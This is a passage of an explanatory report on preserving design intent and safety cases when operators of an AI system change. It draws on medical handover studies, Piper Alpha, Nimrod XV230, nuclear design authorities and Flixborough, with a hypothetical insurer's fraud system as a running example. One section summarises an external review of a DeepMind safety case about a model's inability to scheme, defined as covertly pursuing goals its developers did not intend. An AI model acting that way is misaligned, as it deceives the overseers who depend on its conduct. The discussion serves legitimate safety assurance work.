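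Later studies mostly confirm that doctors adopt the format, but offer less evidence on whether patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine elements were still notably better 18 months after the change, but the researchers found no significant difference in readmissions or in several complications. Such events may be too rare, or depend too little on handovers, for a study of this size to detect an effect. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, reports improvement in every element of the format.

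Keeping up a structured handover is difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls continued compliance the most evident limitation of the programme, and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites recent evidence of lasting safety improvements in a range of settings, but leaves open whether more experienced doctors would keep using the format. Experienced engineers might also be reluctant to go through a checklist with each other.

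### Piper Alpha and shift handover in process plants

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a chemical-safety organisation's summary of the public inquiry, describes how a poor handover contributed. Workers had taken a pump out of service for repair. They had also removed a relief valve from its pipework and loosely fitted a blank plate in the gap, which was not visible from the pump. When the shift ended with the valve job unfinished, the supervisor suspended its work permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff how far the work had got.

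At the shift change, the outgoing crew discussed the pump but did not mention the valve, and nobody had recorded it in the control room or maintenance logs. The pump and the valve had separate permits, which did not refer to each other and were probably filed in different places. When the platform's other pump failed later in the shift, the control-room staff knew only about the pump permit. They had the first pump put back into service, and flammable gas most likely leaked from the loose plate and ignited.

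The information was written down but did not reach the people who needed it. The insurer's model card similarly did not connect the fraud check's weakness to the payment cap. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator*, Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, also blamed poor communication at shift handover. But many other failures made the disaster worse. For example, the crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion.

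Ordinary handovers can look adequate and still leave out a lot. Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995), in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover*, observed 15 handovers at a British oil refinery and checked them for safe behaviours such as preparing, stating safety issues and summarising at the end. No handover included all of them. The handovers lasted one to 11 minutes, and only one person took notes. Most logbooks were blank diaries in which operators recorded what had happened but seldom what might happen next. The researchers saw no misunderstandings, but 15 handovers are too few to rule out rare ones.

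The refinery then replaced the blank diaries with structured logs, which operators helped design for about 55 posts. Of 38 people interviewed about three months later, 71% thought log entries had improved and 66% thought handovers had improved. The researchers did not measure whether incidents became less common.

The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends handovers that are face to face, two-way, and both spoken and written. According to HSE's *Shift handover*, outgoing staff should prepare beforehand and incoming staff should check the information afterwards. There is little research behind such advice. In *Shift Handover After Buncefield*, Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) name an unpublished 1992 study by Lardner as the main primary source, and argue that industry mainly needs to apply what it already knows. At the Buncefield oil depot, where a fuel store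 exploded in 2005, supervisors talked face to face and kept logs, but nobody had settled which information they had to pass on. On the night of the accident, the control-room staff were wrong about which pipeline was filling which tank.

### When the outgoing operator does not come back

Shift workers usually know the plant already, and their colleague will be back the next day, so a handover between them mainly has to cover what has changed. The incoming doctor in the I-PASS study did not need to learn why hospitals give antibiotics, and the outgoing doctor did not have to foresee questions that might come up a year later. When operators change permanently, the new operator may know neither the system nor the reasons for its design, and often has nobody to call.

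In Adamson and colleagues' theory, people who share a picture of how a plant works can manage with brief, largely one-way messages because each can guess what the other means. When their pictures differ, as between an experienced operator and a novice, the listener has to repeat back what they have understood. By this reasoning, this repeating back, known as synthesis by receiver, matters more in a permanent handover than in a shift change.

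Wilkinson and Lardner class a handover as higher-risk if it follows a long absence or passes work from an experienced person to an inexperienced one. The closest case they describe to permanent turnover is the crew change on offshore platforms, where workers return after two or three weeks away. They suggest a reading file to help returning crews catch up, and report anecdotes of companies relying too much on quick conversations in the heliport lounge. These crews have worked on the platform before, so a successor who is new to a system starts further behind.

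The I-PASS result is a good reason for an organisation to hold a structured briefing before an operator leaves, with the successor explaining the main points back, but it isn't a reason to expect 23% fewer errors. A new operator has more to learn than an incoming doctor, so a good briefing might help more, or one conversation might be far too short. The study also didn't test whether people remember a briefing months later, when the insurer's operator may first think of raising the cap.

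With enough notice, an organisation can make a permanent departure more like a series of shift changes. The successor runs the system for several weeks while the outgoing operator is still employed, and each day they discuss what happened and what puzzled the successor. Whenever the outgoing operator has to explain something missing from the runbook or the decision records, one of them adds it, with the reason, before the last day.

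## Can a safety case stay accurate after its authors leave?

A new operator can learn from a decision record why one setting has its value, and from a runbook how to handle one fault. Neither covers whether the whole system will still be safe after a change. Safety-critical industries address that question with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The North Sea oil industry adopted them after Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha, and AI developers have recently begun to take up the idea.

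### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is anything that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can test each one, so a finished case resembles a tree, with the broadest claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

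The argument connecting evidence to a claim is easy to leave out, because what a test shows tends to seem obvious to whoever ran it. Feakins and colleagues found this omission in a published template for AI safety cases. The template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

At the insurer, the evidence is the trial at 200 an hour from the decision record, and the claim is that the live system misses no more than 5% of fraudulent claims. The argument is that the live system runs the same version of the model as the trial, on a similar mix of claims and at the same speed. The payment cap is part of the argument because it keeps the live system at that speed. If a new operator lifts the cap, the trial result is still true but no longer supports the claim, and someone who reviewed only the evidence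 would find nothing wrong.

### A safety case for the claims system

Suppose the first operators had written a small safety case. Its top claim is that fraud losses stay at a level the insurer accepts when the system pays home and motor claims automatically. The argument is that the system can pay a fraudulent claim in only three ways: the fraud check misses it, a member of staff clears it by mistake after the check flags it, or the payment agent pays it before the review is over. The case has a sub-claim for each. The figures that did not appear in the decision record are also invented.

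| Sub-claim | Evidence | Depends on | If the cap rises to 250 | If the cap rises to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fraud check misses no more than 5% of fraudulent claims | Trial on settled claims: 4% missed at 200 an hour | The cap; version 3 of the model; a flagging score of 0.7; at most one complicated claim in ten; summaries in their present form | Unknown: nobody tested this speed | False: the check missed 11% in the trial |
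| 2. Reviewers have the ten minutes they need for each flagged claim | Work logs: two reviewers, and ten flagged claims for every 200 paid, which gives them 12 minutes each | The cap; the number of reviewers; the share of claims flagged | False: 9.6 minutes | False: 8 minutes |
| 3. The payment agent never pays a claim that is still under review | Test with 500 flagged claims | The order in which the agents run | True | True |

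The top claim needs all three sub-claims, so it fails at 300 an hour and at 250. The second sub-claim is useful because it covers the reviewers, whom the decision record for the cap doesn't mention. The people who wrote that record were thinking about the fraud check. A careful successor with only that record would repeat the trial at 250 and, if the result was good, raise the cap and overload the reviewers. With the safety case, the same successor could see that a cap of 250 also requires a third reviewer, who would raise the time available for each flagged claim to 14.4 minutes.

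To see this before changing the cap, the successor has to look up every claim that depends on it. That takes a minute in a safety case with three sub-claims. For a large case, it would help to list the dependent claims beside the cap in the settings, or to require someone to re-examine each one before anyone changes the cap.

Like the runbook, this case covers only what its authors thought of, so it would not help if fraudsters found a fourth way through, such as bribing a reviewer. It also covers only fraud, so the successor could not use it to show that honest customers get the right amount.

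### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had a recently completed safety case for the Nimrod. After the accident, the minister ordered an independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

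The danger had built up over 20 years. XV230 entered service in 1969 with a pipe that carried hot air between the engines and ran close to fuel pipes in a compartment low in the fuselage. BBC News explained that this should not have been a problem at first, because crews used the hot air only to start engines. In the late 1970s the manufacturer added a cooling pack for new electronics that ran on hot air from the same pipe, so the pipe had to stay in use throughout a flight, at 400 to 500°C. Like the insurer's new operator with the cap, the engineers who added the pack changed how the system ran, and an arrangement that had been tolerable became dangerous.

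About ten years later, the manufacturer fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which created a new way for fuel to escape near the pipe. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, lists all three steps, including the original pipe, as design flaws.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the accident. Eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and the pilot of another aircraft reported an explosion. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct. The crew could not reach that part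 of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire suppression.

There had been warnings. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In November 2004, the duct to the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod, which, according to the Review, should have been a wake-up call.

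The safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger. Regulations from September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, more than 30 years after the Nimrod was designed. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's makers, did the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000.

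Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, the hazard that destroyed XV230. BAE's engineers had identified that hazard but had not assessed it properly, and many of the open entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the main meeting and later approved the work without having read any of the reports. The MOD team then classed H73 as "tolerable".

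Someone had recorded the hazard, at least by name, but two of the five conditions, delivery and understanding, were not met. These meetings are a good reason to use the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver explains the main points back, because without opening the file, nobody at the MOD could have explained why H73 was tolerable.

These failures stemmed from the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An operator who inherits an AI system can easily reason the same way. The insurer's new operator might correctly point out that the company had never had a serious problem with fraud, but the cap was the reason it hadn't.

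The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have objected, but none of them had helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. In his speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases. Many safety cases were long and written in obscure language, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sat on a shelf once finished. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them in back offices. For old aircraft, the work often meant searching through decades of design documents without considering how the aircraft had aged.

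At Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector had already said that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". But outsourcing cannot fully explain what went wrong with the Nimrod, because the MOD's own team misjudged H73. Hiring the original manufacturer did not help much either, as it probably had few people left who remembered the reasoning from 1969.

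Turnover and reorganisation also weakened the MOD. Between 1998 and 2006 it merged departments, outsourced support to industry and tried to cut costs by 20% in the organisation that looked after its equipment. Haddon-Cave thought these changes distracted people from airworthiness. But the Nimrod safety case was already wrong when the MOD accepted it, so it is not an example of a good safety case that became inaccurate after its authors left.

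Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but write them in-house, give front-line operators a major role, and make the documents short and easy to understand. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The MOD did not adopt the name, but his criticisms have lasted. *MASSC Issue 3*, the safety case manual from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod safety case. A guide for inspectors from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the shortcomings of the same safety case.

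Operators who inherit an AI system without a safety case can use advice that Haddon-Cave took from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York. The operators should start from how the system runs today, list what could go wrong and what prevents it, and decide which risks need work first. McDermid and Kelly thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that the designers should have written.

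### What makes a safety case living

A living safety case is one that people revise whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes. This takes five things, shown here for the insurer's first sub-claim.

| Feature | Entry for the sub-claim on missed fraud |
|---|---|
| Versioned scope | Version 4 of the case. Valid for home and motor claims, with version 3 of the fraud model, a flagging score of 0.7 and a cap of 200 |
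| Measurements tied to the claim | Share of fraud missed, from the monthly audit. Share of complicated claims, counted daily |
| Triggers for re-evaluation | More than 5% of fraud missed; more than one complicated claim in ten; any change to the cap, the fraud model or the intake agent; a year without review |
| Named owner | The head of claims operations, currently a named person |
| Traceable revisions | Every earlier version, with what changed, why, on what evidence and who approved it |

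The owner's entry gives both a post and a person. A claim assigned only to a person would lose its owner when that person resigned, and if it were assigned only to a post, the insurer might leave that post empty for months without anyone noticing that the claim had no owner. The revisions matter to a successor because an earlier version may explain a puzzling limit. For example, if version 2 of the case allowed 300 payments an hour, the successor will want to know why the limit changed.

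The scope can also contain an expiry condition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a large AI model. The safety case would allow in advance for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeded either allowance, the developer would have to write a new case. A successor could check this condition without understanding the rest of the argument.

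AI systems need this kind of upkeep more than most machines do. Lee and colleagues explain that in older industries, engineers validate a system against fixed requirements, and the argument stays largely stable until the next design change or certification. A company that builds on a rented language model cannot rely on that stability, because the supplier may change the model without telling anyone. If the insurer had rented its fraud model, "version 3" might stop being true overnight, even if the insurer hadn't changed any of its own settings.

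Lee and colleagues offer templates and four reusable patterns of argument, including one called "continuous evolution" for managing updates and redeployment. They also propose three tools. A builder would update the safety case after each round of design or testing and maintain the links between risks, controls and results. A validator would let a government body or accredited third party check the case. A registry would store approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. The registry may be the most valuable tool for a successor, since it would keep the case's history outside the departed team's files. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that a government uses to evaluate tenders, but the three tools are a design for how organisations could work together, and nobody has yet shown that they keep cases accurate for years.

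In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues attach machine-readable labels to each claim. Separate labels record the assumption behind the claim, the monitor that checks that assumption, and the estimated cost of producing new evidence. The software marks a claim as reopened if the monitor detects that the assumption no longer holds, or if the claim's confidence score falls below a threshold.

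When someone changes the system, the team gathers the changes, monitor logs and incident reports, follows the links to the affected claims, and sorts those claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. For the insurer, a cap of 250 would make the first sub-claim uncertain and the second invalid, but leave the third valid. The team then decides which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and how heavily safety depends on it. Once the team has the new evidence, it gives the claim a new version number.

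Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that operates during design, a plugin that rewrites the argument whenever an engineer changes certain mathematical specifications or gets new results from checking them. They demonstrated it on an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. Engineers still have to link results from the second checking tool by hand. They plan to add parts that monitor a running system and manage later changes.

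Even a complete version would detect changes only in what somebody had thought to label. A change to the insurer's cap would reopen the right claims in the safety case, but a slow change in the intake agent's summaries could still go undetected.

Most organisations that keep safety cases do without such tools. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that maintenance is largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that methods for tracing the effects of a change tend to mark more of the case for rework than the change requires. Earlier, *Safety Case Development* warned that the evidence for a large system is spread over many documents, and that without good tools only rigorous human review can keep the links between them consistent. That review is easy to drop when a team is short of people, as it often is after a departure.

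### Safety cases for AI models

Few safety cases for AI have been published, and most are sketches by researchers. In one of the most developed, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but several of their criticisms concern things a successor would need.

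First, the reviewers could not tell what the case covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone or also the software around it, its long-term memory, the tools it can use and its safeguards. The stated setting, "internal deployment", could mean some teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Someone who took over the system and wanted to give the model a new tool, or offer it to another department, could not tell from the published case whether the argument still applied.

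The reviewers also looked for a statement of how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind tests its models at intervals. If a model stays below a warning level, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next test will not reach the dangerous level. But some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the company is working to increase them. The reviewers wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which is the trigger for re-evaluation in the insurer's table.

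The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have more detailed internal documents. They could not establish whether DeepMind used this safety case to decide on a release or wrote it as research. If it was research, they were judging it by a standard it may not have been meant to meet. Either way, a developer's successor team would need the missing information in writing.

Feakins and colleagues at York criticise research on AI safety cases more broadly. Engineers in older industries start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI researchers often concentrate on the moment of release and argue that a model is safe because tests have found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they passed their tests.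 They worry that AI developers will end up with what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", in which a document serves to approve a decision already made.

This matters for handover because a safety case built only on tests contains few of the reasons for design choices. If the insurer's first operators had begun their safety case during design, they would probably have written down, when they chose the cap, that the first sub-claim depends on it.

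Feakins and colleagues may understate how much AI differs from an aircraft engine. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so some of the safety argument has to rest on tests. Feakins and colleagues also criticise published papers, and companies may do more in private. But their point about maintaining a safety case applies to any system that changes after release, and they note that some AI researchers do propose monitoring after deployment.

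### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, who devised the intent specification. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she opposed making them the basis of regulation in the United States. She summarised her reasons in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes*. Her main objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that their system is safe will look for evidence of safety and neglect evidence of danger, and reviewers have the same bias. She thought that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better, and that safety cases would demand impractical levels of expertise from regulators. In a later message, Leveson (2014) added that people who follow a required process avoid the bias because they don't choose which information to give the regulator.

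Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules as a regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias is real and said this is why Britain and Australia require the regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He also pointed out that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, since they imply that a company that follows them will be safe. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also accepted the bias as a credible objection, but they rejected some others, such as the complaint that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, which makes their concession somewhat more persuasive.

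The Nimrod safety case supports Leveson's point about the bias. Its authors assumed that the aircraft was safe, and the independent adviser approved their work without reading it. Wilkinson objected that Leveson relied too much on this one seriously flawed example, and indeed nobody gave the Nimrod case the kind of challenge he had in mind. The example also casts some doubt on her confidence in required processes, because Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check that people had followed the process and to ignore whether the contents were right.

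Bias may do more harm after a handover. A system's first operators usually know which parts of their argument are weak, even if they played them down in writing, but their successor has only the writing. McDermid and Kelly suggested a partial remedy, which Haddon-Cave endorsed: authors should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should indicate where it still needs work. The insurer's case does this by stating that nobody tested speeds between 200 and 300.

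The evidence on accidents is thin and contradictory. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, wrote that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea had stopped since operators there were required to write safety cases. Leveson (2011) claimed nearly the opposite, that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for her statement and said that North Sea data did not support it. But the statistics he pointed to start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they cannot show what changed when the rules were introduced. Zotov's claim is also weak, because the industry changed many other things after Piper Alpha. Major accidents are also so rare that a decade without one proves little.

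The evidence is somewhat better for effects short of preventing accidents. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which reported people's opinions of Britain's offshore rules but not measured effects. It found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

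Habli and colleagues call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and on interviews, in which practitioners were often positive. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, so safety cases need to be compared with the alternatives, and nobody has done that convincingly. None of this research measured whether a safety case helped people who took over a system after those who wrote the safety case had left.

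Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system better, and that software that wrote the case for them might remove that benefit. Gebru and colleagues made the same objection to automatic datasheets. If they are right, most of the benefit goes to the people who write the case, and a successor who only receives the file misses it, even if the file is accurate. The insurer could pass on some of the benefit by asking the successor to re-examine one claim while the first operators are still there. The successor would repeat the trial at 200 an hour, look for a way the claim about missed fraud could be false, and write the next version of the case.

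## How do nuclear and chemical plants keep design intent through change?

A safety case could show the insurer's new operator that a higher payment cap would overload the reviewers, but only if the operator read it before changing the cap. Nuclear and chemical companies rely less on people choosing to check. A nuclear company names people who must understand the plant's design and can refuse changes to it, and a chemical company has to review most changes in writing before making them.

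### The design authority

A nuclear plant may run for 40 years or more. That is probably longer than the careers of its staff and designers, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization*. In 2003, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a report on this problem, *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life*, usually known as INSAG-19.

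Several companies share the design of a nuclear plant. When it opens, they give the operator safety documents and design manuals, but according to the IAEA report they keep much of the specialised knowledge behind the design. Over the following decades, some of these companies will probably be sold or close. Meanwhile, parts age, regulators raise their standards and managers want more output, and the resulting changes to the plant can affect one another.

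INSAG-19 therefore recommends that every operating organisation have a design authority, a function formally responsible for keeping the design knowledge and approving every design change. Its staff keep drawings, calculations and specifications up to date, make the knowledge available to everyone in the organisation who needs it, and recover any that the organisation has lost. Their most important power is to reject changes that would undermine the design, and the IAEA wants the organisation to put that power in writing.

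The IAEA says a design authority must understand in detail why the design is as it is. The authority must also know the research behind the design, the assumptions about how people would run the plant, and the calculations, which it should be able to repeat. At the insurer, someone would have to know about the trial behind the payment cap and be able to run it again.

No operator knows every component this well, so the design authority may assign parts of the plant to "responsible designers", usually the original suppliers. Unlike ordinary subcontractors, these companies have a formal duty to maintain their specialised knowledge. The design authority is still responsible for the whole plant, and must know enough to understand the designers' work and how it affects the rest of the plant. The operator also needs a plan in case it loses a responsible designer.

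In aviation, the manufacturer holds the regulator's approval for a type of aircraft. Nuclear operators carry more of the responsibility for the design, partly because many plants are unique combinations of reactor, other equipment and site. The insurer's system is like a nuclear plant in this respect, because only the insurer can judge how the model, the cap and the reviewers fit together.

The IAEA advises regulators to check that a plant has named its design authority and responsible designers, set the limits of their roles, and used design knowledge when approving changes. They should also check that someone has analysed the combined effect of many changes. In Britain, ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) gives inspectors more specific questions to ask, including whether the authority is independent of the people who run the plant, reports to the board, and can recommend stopping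 operations. ONR also expects succession plans for posts that only one person can fill, and arrangements for recording what key people know informally.

Small companies may find this hard. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* calls it particularly challenging for new operators and for those that bought a finished plant. INSAG-19 bases its case for design authorities on engineering experience and has no data comparing plants with and without them. Its main lesson for AI is easy to apply, though. Whoever approves a change to the insurer's cap should not be judged on the number of claims closed.

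### When a plant loses its design basis

Some plants have already lost part of their design basis, meaning the requirements, assumptions and analyses behind the design. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, attributes this mainly to poor control of changes and of the records that should reflect them. Some information never reached the operator because suppliers treated it as a trade secret or kept the test data. Other information disappeared when a supplier closed. Staff may not notice for years because daily operation seldom requires the missing information. They find the gap when they want to increase the plant's power, replace a major component or extend the plant's life.

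In one IAEA example, a plant replaced the motor control centres, the electrical cabinets that run pumps and valves, in its emergency cooling system to meet stricter earthquake requirements. The new cabinets matched the old ones in "form, fit and function", a standard good enough for ordinary commercial equipment. But in the start-up test they failed to switch correctly from normal to emergency power. The old cabinets had switched in 100 milliseconds, and the new ones took more than 140. Nobody had told the contractor about the timing requirement. The plant also had records of earlier trouble with switching times, but nobody had used them to update the specification.

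In another case, engineers added booster pumps to a system that sprays water on burning turbines. They used flow switches because the fire code did not allow relief valves in line with such pumps. However, the same water system also cooled the plant, and the code for pressurised pipes required relief valves. The designers had considered only one of the system's two purposes. After installation, heat from nearby steam lines made the standing water expand and over-pressurise the system. The plant solved the problem by separating the fire system from the main water system.

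Restoring lost knowledge is a project in its own right, which the IAEA calls design basis reconstitution. It has roughly six steps:

1. Find out why the information was lost and repair the process, or the plant will lose it again.
2. List the known gaps and choose which matter, based on risk and on which equipment causes daily trouble.
3. Fix a "freeze point", a date that determines which versions of the documents and the plant the team will examine.
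4. Take a "vertical slice" through each chosen system: identify its key requirements, check that the design documents reflect them, then check the operating procedures, and inspect the equipment itself.
5. Give the problems to a separate team to resolve, because engineers who stop to solve each one will never finish looking.
6. Account for everything that changed after the freeze point, and put the results into the plant's normal records.

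The IAEA warns that a "complete" reconstitution of the design basis will probably fail. Companies have abandoned such projects or cut them back after underestimating the work. Plants that needed to restore the design basis of every system almost always closed because the cost was too high. In most of these cases, the regulator had withdrawn the licence because the information was lost.

Even after a plant finishes documenting its design, the documents may not help for a long time. In 1992 a valve at Barsebäck in Sweden opened by mistake, and the discharge tore off insulation, which clogged the strainers of the emergency cooling system. The safety analysis had considered loose insulation but concluded that it would not threaten the cooling. Engineers at Forsmark, another Swedish plant, found similar problems in their own analysis. From 1995 to 1999 they worked with the original supplier to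 document how their plant was designed and why, partly for the benefit of younger staff. According to the IAEA, Forsmark has only recently begun to use the documents as it intended, so the project met the first of the five conditions long before the last.

An insurer that had lost all its records could do a small reconstitution. It would save a copy of the models, instructions and settings as they stood on one day, then start with the payment agent because that agent sends out the money. It would investigate the cap of 200 first, since the cap slows payment for no obvious reason. A trial at several speeds would show that checks are less reliable when rushed. The trial could not show whether the first operators had chosen 200 for that reason, but the new operator would know enough to leave the cap in place.

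### Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. According to the official inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), many more people would have been on site on a weekday. The works made an ingredient of nylon. One section passed cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, through a series of reactors at 155°C and high pressure.

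The trouble began with two changes that nobody treated as changes. *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024) explains that staff had sprayed a small leak on one reactor with cooling water containing nitrates, which cracked the steel. Staff found the crack in late March, and the next day managers decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a pipe. They wanted to restart as quickly as possible and regarded the pipe as a routine plumbing job.

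The openings on either side were 28 inches wide and at different heights. The largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches wide, so the engineers made a bent section from it and connected the ends with flexible joints called bellows. Nobody calculated whether the pipe and bellows could withstand the forces on them. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. One engineer sketched supports for the pipe, but nobody installed them. Mundy quotes the inquiry's finding that nobody pressure-tested the assembly before fitting it.

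The plant then ran for almost two months without obvious problems. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports later calculations showing that the bellows were likely to fail at about 10.3 bar. The relief valve meant to protect the plant from excess pressure would open only at 11 bar. A relief valve protects equipment only if the equipment can withstand the pressure at which the valve opens, and the new pipe did not meet that condition. The inquiry concluded that the pipe failed when pressure and temperature rose higher than before during a start-up. The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* notes that engineers have since proposed other causes, but the pipe was poorly designed whichever explanation is correct.

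Operator turnover also mattered. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and Nypro, which was partway through a reorganisation, had not replaced him. In the meantime the services engineer, whose background was electrical, coordinated the engineering department. The inquiry found that he was not qualified for this and that Nypro should not have asked him to do it even briefly. Nobody left on site had the qualifications and authority to handle a complex mechanical problem and insist on the necessary precautions. The works engineer might also have approved the pipe, but the people who made the decision were less likely than he was to see what was wrong with it.

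### The US rule on managing change

Flixborough led chemical companies to adopt management of change, under which someone must describe, review, approve and record a change before making it. In the United States, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) made this a legal duty for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. OSHA is the federal regulator of workplace safety. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), a chapter from a US Energy Department handbook, quotes the relevant paragraph, 29 CFR 1910.119(l). It works as follows:

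1. The employer decides whether the change needs a review. The rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification.
2. Before the change, the employer considers its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will take or last, and who must authorise it.
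3. The employer informs and trains everyone whose work the change affects, including contractors, before restarting the process.
4. The employer updates the written safety information and the operating procedures if the change has made them inaccurate.

The last two steps are the most useful for a successor. At Flixborough, they would have required someone to add the pipe to the plant's drawings and then explain it to the people starting the plant. *Management of change*, in the Washington Administrative Code, sets a nearly identical rule for Washington State.

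The rule does not fully protect design intent, because it requires employers to give a technical basis for a change but does not explicitly require them to give the reason for the existing arrangement. An employer could describe the benefits of removing a valve without finding out why an earlier engineer put it there. A good safety assessment should uncover the reason, but the assessor may not know to look for it. ONR's guidance protects design intent better, because inspectors have to check that people change a plant with full knowledge of that intent.

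In a letter of interpretation, OSHA (2006) said it also expected employers to retain enough records of past reviews to audit a representative number. The letter cites industry guidance that documents on equipment's design intent should be available for the life of the process. An AI operator should keep both kinds of record. If the insurer deleted its change requests after a year, a successor could not learn that someone had already tried a cap of 300 and gone back to 200.

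There is little good evidence on how well companies comply. ISHN's *Managing process changes*, a trade press article, reports that OSHA often finds failures in how companies manage changes to equipment design and operating procedures, but it gives no rates. An IChemE article on Flixborough lists poor management of change among the underlying causes of many later accidents, including Piper Alpha. The failures therefore continued after companies knew about the problem. But accident reports don't cover the changes that a review stopped, so they cannot show how many accidents the rule has prevented.

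### When the change is a person

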